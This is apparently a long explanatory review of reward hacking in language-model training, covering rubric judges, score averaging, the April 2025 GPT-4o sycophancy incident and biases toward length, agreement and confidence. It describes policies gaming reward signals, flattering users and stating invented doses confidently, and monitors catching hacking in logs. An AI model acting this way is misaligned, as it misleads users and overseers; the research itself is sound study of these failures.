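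The team hypothesizes that the policies did not exploit two of the biases because the favored features were rare in their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy writes. If one response in 10,000 to an ordinary instruction ended with good wishes, and the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, the feature would appear for only about one prompt in 625, so the policy would rarely get the chance to learn that it increases the reward. The team adds that longer training might have led to hacking in these two runs as well.

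People who favour rubrics can reply that the planted bonus was very large. The team counted a clean score above 0.5 as success, so the feature alone was worth as much as the difference between a complete failure and a borderline success. The experiment also didn't test an ordinary reward model, so it can't show that judge models are easier to exploit.

They can also point out that hacking left traces in the training logs. The team gave a monitoring agent the policy's responses and their total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent identified when hacking began to within 16 steps in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

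### Rubric training without a planted bias

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies exploit ordinary judges as well. The team works at Scale AI and includes several of the *Rubrics as Rewards* researchers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts for five passes through the data. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* had also used, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

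Every 25 steps, the team examined the criteria that the judge said the policy had newly satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, all three panel members rejected 39% of these successes at the start of training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they rejected 15% to 21%, and the share did not grow. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

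The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept a response that met only part of a criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a criterion worth 0.7 requires the response to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. If the judge gave the dangerous full-dose response credit for its arithmetic alone, that response's reward would rise from 0.38 to 0.51, above the safe response's 0.49.

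Better judging did not solve every problem. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the responses without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

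Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid something or be factually correct carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing longer answers with more claims, and the number of false claims also rose.

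This also casts some doubt on the earlier HealthBench gains, because about three quarters of that benchmark's weight is for things a response includes. But nobody has shown that the judges without rubrics were right. They are language models with their own biases, no human raters compared the two sets of responses, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Repairing the rubrics

One remedy, suggested by Mahmoud and colleagues, is to add criteria that penalize mistakes, but this may be hard to do well. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language model wrote pitfalls too vague to catch real errors.

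Other proposals change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair faulty rubrics before training. Either could be combined with a stronger judge. In the Scale AI experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the drop in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 for medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science.

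A reward can also combine a rubric with an overall score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports that when an open model replaced GPT-5 as the rubric writer, results dropped noticeably if the reward came from the rubric alone. Adding an overall score and programmatic checks closed much of the gap, probably because they covered what the weaker rubrics missed.

Rubric judges already do well on tests with fixed responses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest open model that returns a single score. But it calls for larger reinforcement-learning studies, with more policy sizes and more real-world tasks, to test whether rubric rewards are reliable in training.

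## Does averaging the three scores lose anything that matters?

If helpfulness, correctness and coherence nearly always rise and fall together, how developers combine them hardly matters. We can check this in HelpSteer2's human ratings, because Wang and colleagues published how much each rating varies and how strongly it correlates with helpfulness (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two move together perfectly).

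| Attribute | Mean (0 to 4) | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.43 |

### What the average measures

A plain average gives each score a third of the weight, but coherence varies so little in HelpSteer2 that it has less than a third of the influence on the result.

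To see how much less, we can split up the variance of the three scores' total, T. Each score contributes its own variance plus its covariances with the other two, so the share that score a supplies is

$$\text{share}_a = \frac{\text{Cov}(s_a,\,T)}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad T = s_{\text{help}} + s_{\text{corr}} + s_{\text{coh}}.$$

Dividing T by three to get the mean doesn't change the shares. Wang and colleagues don't report the correlation between correctness and coherence, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.5, about the same as the correlation between helpfulness and coherence.

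| Covariance of | with helpfulness | with correctness | with coherence | Row total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.61 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 3.54 | 42.5% |
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.61 | 0.41 | 3.54 | 42.5% |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 15% |

Coherence supplies about 15% of the mean's variance instead of a third, and the mean correlates at about 0.97 with helpfulness alone. The value assumed for the missing correlation has little effect on coherence's share. Given the two published correlations, the missing one must lie between 0.18 and 0.76, which keeps that share between 13% and 17%. The mean's correlation with helpfulness would be at least 0.94 anywhere in that range.

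The exact weights matter even less. Wang and colleagues' weighted goodness score correlates at about 0.998 with the plain mean under the same assumption. Coherence has 24% of the weight in that score but accounts for only 9% of its variance.

Standardizing the scores before adding them, as GDPO does within each group of responses, has a larger effect. If all three ratings had the same spread across the dataset, coherence's share would nearly double, to 29%.

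### Two readings of the same numbers

Averaging may lose very little. When helpfulness and correctness agree, any sensible rule for combining them gives much the same ranking. In HelpSteer2, the gap between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. Response A, the reassuring answer with the wrong dose, had a gap of 3 points, and gaps that large can't make up more than about 2% of the dataset, whatever the shape of the distribution. This would also explain why a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did about as well as one trained on all five attributes.

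The average may still help to break ties in helpfulness, because correctness or coherence could show which response was better. When Wang and colleagues turned their training data into preference pairs, they discarded every pair in which both responses had the same helpfulness rating. That left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 pairs, so about 29% were ties.

A less favorable interpretation is that the correctness rating nearly duplicates the helpfulness rating, so it offers no independent check. There were already signs of this in the first HelpSteer dataset, where Wang and colleagues reported that the other four attributes together accounted for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone, with a correlation of 0.8525, accounted for 72.7%. The team attributes the even higher correlation in HelpSteer2 to stronger models, since helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy once nearly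 every response is coherent. The guidelines also define the two qualities in overlapping ways, which probably contributes.

The helpfulness and correctness ratings also seem to share some errors. Averaging three annotators whose agreement (kappa) is 0.79 gives a rating with a reliability of about 0.92, by the standard formula 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79). If errors in the two ratings were independent, their correlation couldn't exceed about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, but it is 0.943. This is a rough calculation, because kappa isn't quite the same as reliability and the team filtered the data heavily. Shared errors are plausible, though, because an annotator who misses a false claim will probably rate the response too highly for both correctness and helpfulness. Averaging the two ratings won't cancel that mistake.

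### From ordinary responses to trained ones

Both readings concern responses that did not come from a policy trained to score well on these ratings. Training pushes a policy toward whatever raises the combined score, including unusual responses on which the individual scores disagree.

Suppose a few answers about a child's medicine include a precise dosing schedule that the policy made up. The schedule looks useful, so the reward model adds 0.6 for helpfulness but takes off only 0.3 for correctness, and the average of the three scores rises by 0.1. If one response in 200 had such a schedule, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness would hardly change, so the high correlation at the start of training would not reveal the problem. But each update would make the schedules more common, until perhaps most of the policy's answers had one.

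The published correlation also combines variation between prompts with variation between responses to the same prompt. A hard prompt tends to lower helpfulness and correctness for every response, but GRPO ignores differences between prompts because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. The correlation among those responses could be well below 0.943, especially late in training when all of them are fairly good. Wang and colleagues don't report it, but the dataset is public and has two responses per prompt, so anyone could calculate how often the response rated more helpful is rated less correct.

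### What happened to the HelpSteer2 policies

Wang and colleagues trained policies on the combined score, with mixed results. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on example conversations, then tried two algorithms on it.

The first algorithm was direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. DPO ran in two stages. The first stage used HelpSteer2's human-rated pairs, ranked by helpfulness alone. In the second stage, called iterative DPO, the policy wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 other prompts, and the responses with the highest and lowest combined scores for each prompt became a new pair. The second algorithm, PPO, used HelpSteer2's prompts and the combined score as the reward.

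| Policy | TruthfulQA | MT Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.6025 | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| DPO on helpfulness ratings | 0.6321 | 8.04 | 41.8 | 30.7 |
| Iterative DPO on the combined score | 0.6328 | 8.09 | 42.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO on the combined score | 0.5629 | 8.13 | 39.9 | 33.2 |

PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.04, while scores on the three conversational benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Critics of averaging would expect this drop in accuracy with no apparent loss of conversational quality. But iterative DPO used the same combined score and produced the highest TruthfulQA result of any policy the team trained.

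The contrast is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of DPO's improvement came from the first stage, before the combined score was used. The second stage added only 0.0007. So the combined score did not visibly hurt DPO, but it accounts for almost none of the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the human ratings. They argue that pairs ranked by helpfulness also teach the policy to tell right answers from wrong ones, because helpfulness follows correctness so closely.

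They suspect that the drop under PPO came from a shortage of multiple-choice questions in HelpSteer2's prompts. The version of TruthfulQA they used is a multiple-choice test, so the policy could have become worse at that format without giving users more false answers. They also note that another team saw a similar drop with PPO.

A shortage of multiple-choice questions can't be the whole explanation, since the first DPO stage used the same prompts and raised the score. PPO may be more sensitive to the shortage because it trains on the policy's own responses, so the policy can drift further than in the first DPO stage, which used a fixed set of responses that people had rated. The team's own method, which asks the model for the highest score on each of the three qualities instead of adding the scores up, also lowered TruthfulQA slightly, to about 0.591. Without a PPO run on helpfulness alone,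 or one with a different combining rule, we can't tell how much of the drop came from averaging.

More recent results suggest that the average can miss differences that show up in a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the plain mean of a GPT-5.4 judge's scores and also had GPT-5.4 choose between the trained and untrained models' answers. On three open-ended benchmarks, the mean rose by only 0.004 to 0.007 (roughly 0.04 to 0.06 points on the judge's 0–9 scale), but the judge preferred the trained model's answers 59%, 58% and 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

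The missing information could be real quality that the three scores are too coarse to capture. Or it could be something like style, which may affect the direct comparison but which the scores rightly leave out. Either way, it could be lost when the judge assigns the scores, before they are averaged.

### Can judges and reward models tell the qualities apart?

Averaging three scores makes more sense if each one measures something different, but people often fail to rate qualities separately. Someone who likes an essay overall may rate both its grammar and its argument too highly. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have studied it since at least 1920. To limit it, the main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) use judges that consider one criterion at a time.

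*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of this halo effect in language models. It had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills, along with 1,400 English essays. It used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness, then measured how strongly the remaining errors in the five scores were correlated. When a model gave all its scores in a single call, a common impression of the essay influenced them. Asking for each score in a separate call cut the halo effect by half.

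In Sunkavalli's main comparison, the models appeared to show at least as much halo as trained human markers. But when he compared people and models scoring the same essays on the same scales, he found no convincing difference. Halo therefore affects both people and models, so replacing human annotators with a judge model doesn't remove it. He also found that averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but not more accurate, because the judge's systematic errors remained.

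A HelpSteer-style reward model computes every score from the same internal representation of the response, so it works much like a judge that gives all its scores in one call. Nobody seems to have tested whether training a separate network for each quality would reduce the overlap among the scores.

Judges of chatbot responses have similar problems. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria they scored. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, gave criterion scores that explained less than 10% of the variance in its overall verdicts, so they reveal little about why it prefers a response. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also warns that language models often confuse distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

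High correlations between scores don't prove that a judge is failing to separate the criteria, since good responses tend to be good in several ways. A more direct test is to change one thing in a response and check whether the judge's verdict changes as it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) did this with seven judges in four subject areas, using human annotators to decide how each edit should affect the verdict. On scales from 0 to 1, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes in style but only 0.319 for responding to changes in content. They usually detected when a claim became broader, but often missed it when a claim became more definite, as when "this dose may be safe" becomes "this dose is safe". If a correctness score also misses such changes, a policy could sound more certain without losing much reward.

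Coherence has the opposite problem. Its scores differ from the others partly because they are noisy. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that LLM judges' reliability on HelpSteer2 responses was 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence, compared with 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity. Human annotators were also less reliable on coherence. Its low correlation with helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that coherence adds useful information.

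In *Probing Preference Representations* (November 2025), Huo, Wang and colleagues froze each reward model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from the model's internal representation of a response. If the probe succeeds, the representation must contain information about those labels. They tested six qualities: harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes.

No reward model ranked near the top on all six. On the harder version of the test, where the probe had to label responses as incorrect, partially correct or correct, accuracy ranged from 27% to 52%, while guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. The best model on correctness, with 8 billion parameters, scored 51.5% on this version, compared with 71.8% for helpfulness. So reward models appear to contain much clearer information about whether a response seems helpful than about how correct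 it is.

This evidence is limited, mainly because a probe shows that a representation contains some information, but the reward model may not use it when assigning the reward. Some probes may also have learned little beyond which label was most common. For example, five quite different models all scored 90.9% on the easier complexity test. The labels for helpfulness and correctness also divide the scale differently, so the probes' accuracies on the two aren't strictly comparable.

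To test whether the probe results matter in practice, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO. For every quality, reward models with higher probe accuracy tended to produce policies with higher win rates, with correlations above 0.8. But the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of preference data, and more data could have improved both the win rates and the probe accuracy for every quality, so the result doesn't show that better information about correctness alone would make a policy more accurate.

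### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows what can happen when the balance between rewards changes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

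OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

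OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model toward sycophancy.

A calculation shows how this could happen, although OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said exactly how it combines the signals. Suppose the woman writing to her brother tells ChatGPT that the quarrel was entirely his fault. One response gently questions this and another agrees. The primary signal scores the candid response one point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable one two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid response's combined score is 0.4 points higher. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the agreeable response's is 0.2 points higher. Training would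 then favor the agreeable response, even though neither signal had become less accurate.

The thumbs signal had looked useful because, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. So it probably agreed with the primary signal on most responses. The two would have differed mainly when the user wanted to hear something untrue or unwise, and training could make responses that say such things more common. HelpSteer2's correlations don't rule out the same kind of divergence.

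OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good, and none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the trials seemed to like it. The trials' measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used.

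If the weights were the problem, OpenAI could have kept the thumbs signal and given it less influence, or required a minimum score on the primary signal. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. If he is right, a better formula might not be enough.

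OpenAI's update is only indirect evidence about averaging helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The reward signals came from different sources, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. But it said each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is a reason to test a combined reward as a whole.

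### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would separate two possible problems, a poor rule for combining the scores and a correctness score that mostly repeats helpfulness. It would need at least four rewards, with the same starting policy, prompts and algorithm for each:

| Reward | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness score alone | Whether the other two scores add anything |
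| Plain mean of the three scores | The usual recipe |
| The same three scores, with a minimum for correctness | Whether the combining rule matters |
| Plain mean, with correctness from a judge that checks facts | Whether an independent correctness score matters |

People with search tools should then check the responses for errors at several points in training, without seeing the scores. Some prompts should have known answers that the first three rewards can't use. Then part of the accuracy measure wouldn't depend on anyone's judgement. The comparison should be between policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, because otherwise a run could look better simply because its policy had changed less. Each reward would also need several runs, since a difference the size of the TruthfulQA drop could be partly due to chance.

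If all four policies make about the same number of errors, averaging loses little that matters. If only the third and fourth do better than the plain mean, the existing correctness score contains useful information that averaging loses. If only the fourth does better, changing the formula won't help much, and developers need a better source of information about what is true.

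## Which reward-model biases do trained models exploit?

A reward model can have a bias, such as scoring long responses too highly, that a policy trained on its scores may not learn to exploit. Researchers can find the bias by scoring a fixed set of responses. To find out whether a policy exploits it, they have to train one and see whether long responses become more common. They also need some idea of what would have happened with a reward that didn't favour length.

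### From a pattern in the data to a habit

Several things have to happen before a policy exploits a bias. With length, they would go like this:

1. In the preference data, the longer response wins somewhat more often than the shorter one.
2. The reward model comes to treat length as a sign of quality, even where the extra words add nothing.
3. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and some happen to be longer than others.
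4. The longer ones score above the baseline, so the update makes responses like them more likely.

If any step fails, the trained model doesn't exploit the bias. For example, two of the bonuses that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their judges had no effect on training, probably because the policies rarely produced the features those bonuses rewarded.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far optimization can shift a policy. They start from the same ideal policy as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, which weights each response by exp(r/β). Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have some feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the responses with the feature, and m₀ the average over those without it. Training then changes the share by

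$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

The feature becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model always or never writes the feature, how often the feature appears doesn't change, because the factor p(1 − p) is zero.

Suppose the woman writing to her brother says that the quarrel was entirely his fault. Of the starting model's responses, 20% agree with her, and the reward model scores all of those one point higher than the rest. The share that agrees rises to 40% with β at 1 and to 93% with β at 0.25. If only one response in 1,000 had agreed at the start, the same one-point advantage would raise the share to 0.3% with β at 1 and to 5% with β at 0.25.

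Average rewards can be misleading here, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose instead that candid responses all score 1, while agreeable ones score 0 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. The agreeable responses average only 0.4. With β at 10, which is a very strong penalty, training lowers their share slightly, from 20% to 19%. With β at 1, it raises their share to 37%, because the few that score 4 become so much more likely. So a reward model can favour candour on average and still train a policy to flatter. (Real training only approximates this ideal policy.)

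### Length

The best evidence of exploitation is for length bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has machine-generated preferences between chatbot replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
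|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To isolate the effect of length, the team sorted responses into narrow length bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose within bands, and nearly all of the gain came from responses becoming more than twice as long. Stack responses were already close to the length limit before training, which may be why length explains less of the gain there.

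They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only on length, giving the highest reward at a target length and less for anything shorter or longer. Policies trained with this formula did about as well as those trained with a learned reward model, which suggests that the learned models did little more than reward longer text.

However, length alone did not explain the evaluators' preferences. When the team picked the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model, the picks averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length won 56% with a shorter average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. Padding by repetition would have moved the policy far from its starting model, so it may have had to write more descriptive answers instead.

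OpenAI models evaluated the responses in place of humans, and they may themselves favour longer responses. The growth in length, however, doesn't depend on any evaluator. The team tried to stop it with a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length and several other changes to PPO, but wherever training still raised the reward, responses ended up longer than before.

Newer reward models behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 built on a small language model called DeBERTa. For each school mathematics problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer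 the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution was short or long.

The DeBERTa model's accuracy was 49.5% with the shorter correct solution, no better than chance, and 83.7% with the lengthened one. The four newer models were more accurate with the shorter one, at 75% to 85%, compared with 56% to 71% for the longer one. Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the old bias toward longer answers from training data have overcorrected.

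On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, however, the two newer Llama-based models still tended to give longer responses higher rewards, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 between reward and length. This may be partly justified, if the longer responses were better. When the team compared 64 responses to the same prompt, which is closer to what GRPO does, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

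A policy trained on one of the newer reward models could learn to skip useful steps in a solution, but Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, so they could not test whether it would.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is when a model flatters users or agrees with them against the evidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which response people had chosen. No single feature changed the probability that people chose a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though people also favoured truthful responses.

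The team also tested the preference reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic replies still scored higher 45% of the time.

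The 95% figure probably exaggerates the bias. The brief corrections included no explanation, so the reward model may partly have been rewarding detail. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. The 45% figure is more worrying because both replies included reasons.

The evidence from training is mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But when the team used the same reward model for best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the model repeated users' mistakes less often. Best-of-N started from a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the reward model's bias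 alone doesn't determine what a policy learns.

Newer reward models are still biased towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The reward models favoured wrong suggestions between 24% of the time (an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model) and 63% of the time (DeBERTa). The recent Allen Institute model favoured wrong suggestions 58% of the time and right ones 99.6% of the time. A reward model that nearly always favours correct suggestions can therefore also favour many wrong ones.

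Shapira and colleagues linked this kind of bias to the effects of optimization. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each, had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N increased, best-of-N selected sycophantic responses more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

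A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model over the whole set. This is a little surprising, because corrections had a higher average score than endorsements on most prompts. Perhaps a few very high-scoring endorsements outweighed the averages, as in the example with scores of 0 and 4. The policy may also have learned a general habit of agreeing from the prompts where agreeing scored higher. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without more training runs.

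### How annotators' choices become a reward for agreement

A preference reward model may not favour agreement even if annotators usually do. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. Strong preferences therefore affect the gap more than weak ones.

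For example, suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response. In the tenth pair, the agreeing response is so bad that only 1% prefer it. Agreeing responses win 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds are

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.36 - 0.46 = -0.10.$$

The reward would slightly favour correction. The bias becomes a problem when annotators like agreement and rarely see a case of it bad enough that they dislike it.

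Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will also be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. This is plausible but untested. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which OpenAI used in its April 2025 GPT-4o update, come from the users who wrote the prompts. An independent annotator might still favour a supportive tone, but could prefer a correction without having to admit to being wrong.

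### Sycophancy that was there already

Sycophancy in a trained model may not come from the reward model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their three benchmarks test whether a model abandons correct answers when a user objects, whether it agrees with users' opinions, and whether it avoids challenging users who ask for personal advice.

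Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After fine-tuning on example responses, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about reward models. The three model families used DPO or a related method, which trains on fixed pairs of responses. No separate reward model scored the policy's own responses at that stage, so the policies had less opportunity to learn whatever a reward model overrates.

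SmolLM3's agreement with users' opinions may also have had little room to increase, since it was already 91.8% before preference training and was the same afterward. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, p(1 − p) is only 0.08 at that rate, compared with 0.25 when half of responses agree.

The preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that correlates with sycophantic answers, and the chosen responses in the preference data scored higher along it than the rejected ones. But the fine-tuning examples scored about as high on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many. Stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of these examples, so some of the sycophancy could have come from an earlier model's reward and reached the new model through its training data.

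*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. The study tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only been pretrained were influenced by a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with later training gave up its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from.

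These results are reasonably consistent. Models already give some sycophantic responses after pretraining and fine-tuning, and a reward that favours those responses can then make them more common. The size of this effect probably varies between models, and sycophancy could also increase during later training for reasons other than a biased reward model. For example, OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeing with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as training on verifiable rewards.

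### Expressed confidence

Preference reward models often penalize honest expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A reward model that can do the task should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer.

Hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, and the smallest Skywork model's fell the most, by 30.6. On school mathematics, the main Skywork model scored a correct but hedged answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

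Hedging a wrong answer also usually lowered its score, though it should have raised it. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the main Skywork model scored the hedged version higher only 2.4% of the time. The Allen Institute model was an exception on one of the four datasets, where it scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time.

The team also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the reward model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on questions it couldn't. The correlation between the label it favoured and its accuracy ranged from about zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the main Skywork model.

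Training on a reward like this could lead a policy to answer a question about a child's medicine with "the dose is 5 ml" when it ought to tell the parent to check. The size of the penalty suggests this, and most policies can easily write either version. But this experiment only tested reward models.

### Formatting

There is less evidence on formatting. The RM-Bench results for NVIDIA's and Skywork's reward models show that sensitivity to style varies widely, but they don't show how much of it is sensitivity to headings and bullet points.

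Policies can learn to exploit formatting when the reward for it is large enough, since one of the two policies trained with a deliberately added bonus for a fixed format learned to exploit it. That bonus was large and artificial, whereas an ordinary reward model might give tidy formatting a much smaller advantage. Such an advantage is sometimes justified, because a list of steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph.

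Reward models can also give high scores to text that means nothing at all.

### Model style and answer order

Language models have recognizable writing styles, and a reward model may favour some of them. Fein and colleagues tested this on 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts. For each response, they calculated how likely each of ten models was to produce it, compared with the median of the others. If a response is much more likely under a Llama model than under the rest, it probably reads like Llama.

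All five reward models gave slightly different scores to different styles. The absolute correlation between reward and resemblance to a given model averaged 0.08 to 0.12, or about 1% of the variation in how the responses rank. For some individual models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The test can't fully separate style from quality, since some of the ten models may write better than others.

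Under GRPO, a bonus for the policy's own style cancels out if all the responses in a group share that style. If some responses were closer to the favoured style than others, training would push the policy towards it. Fein and colleagues suggest that the reward model's sensitivity to the policy's style may help explain why reinforcement learning works better when the two models come from the same family.

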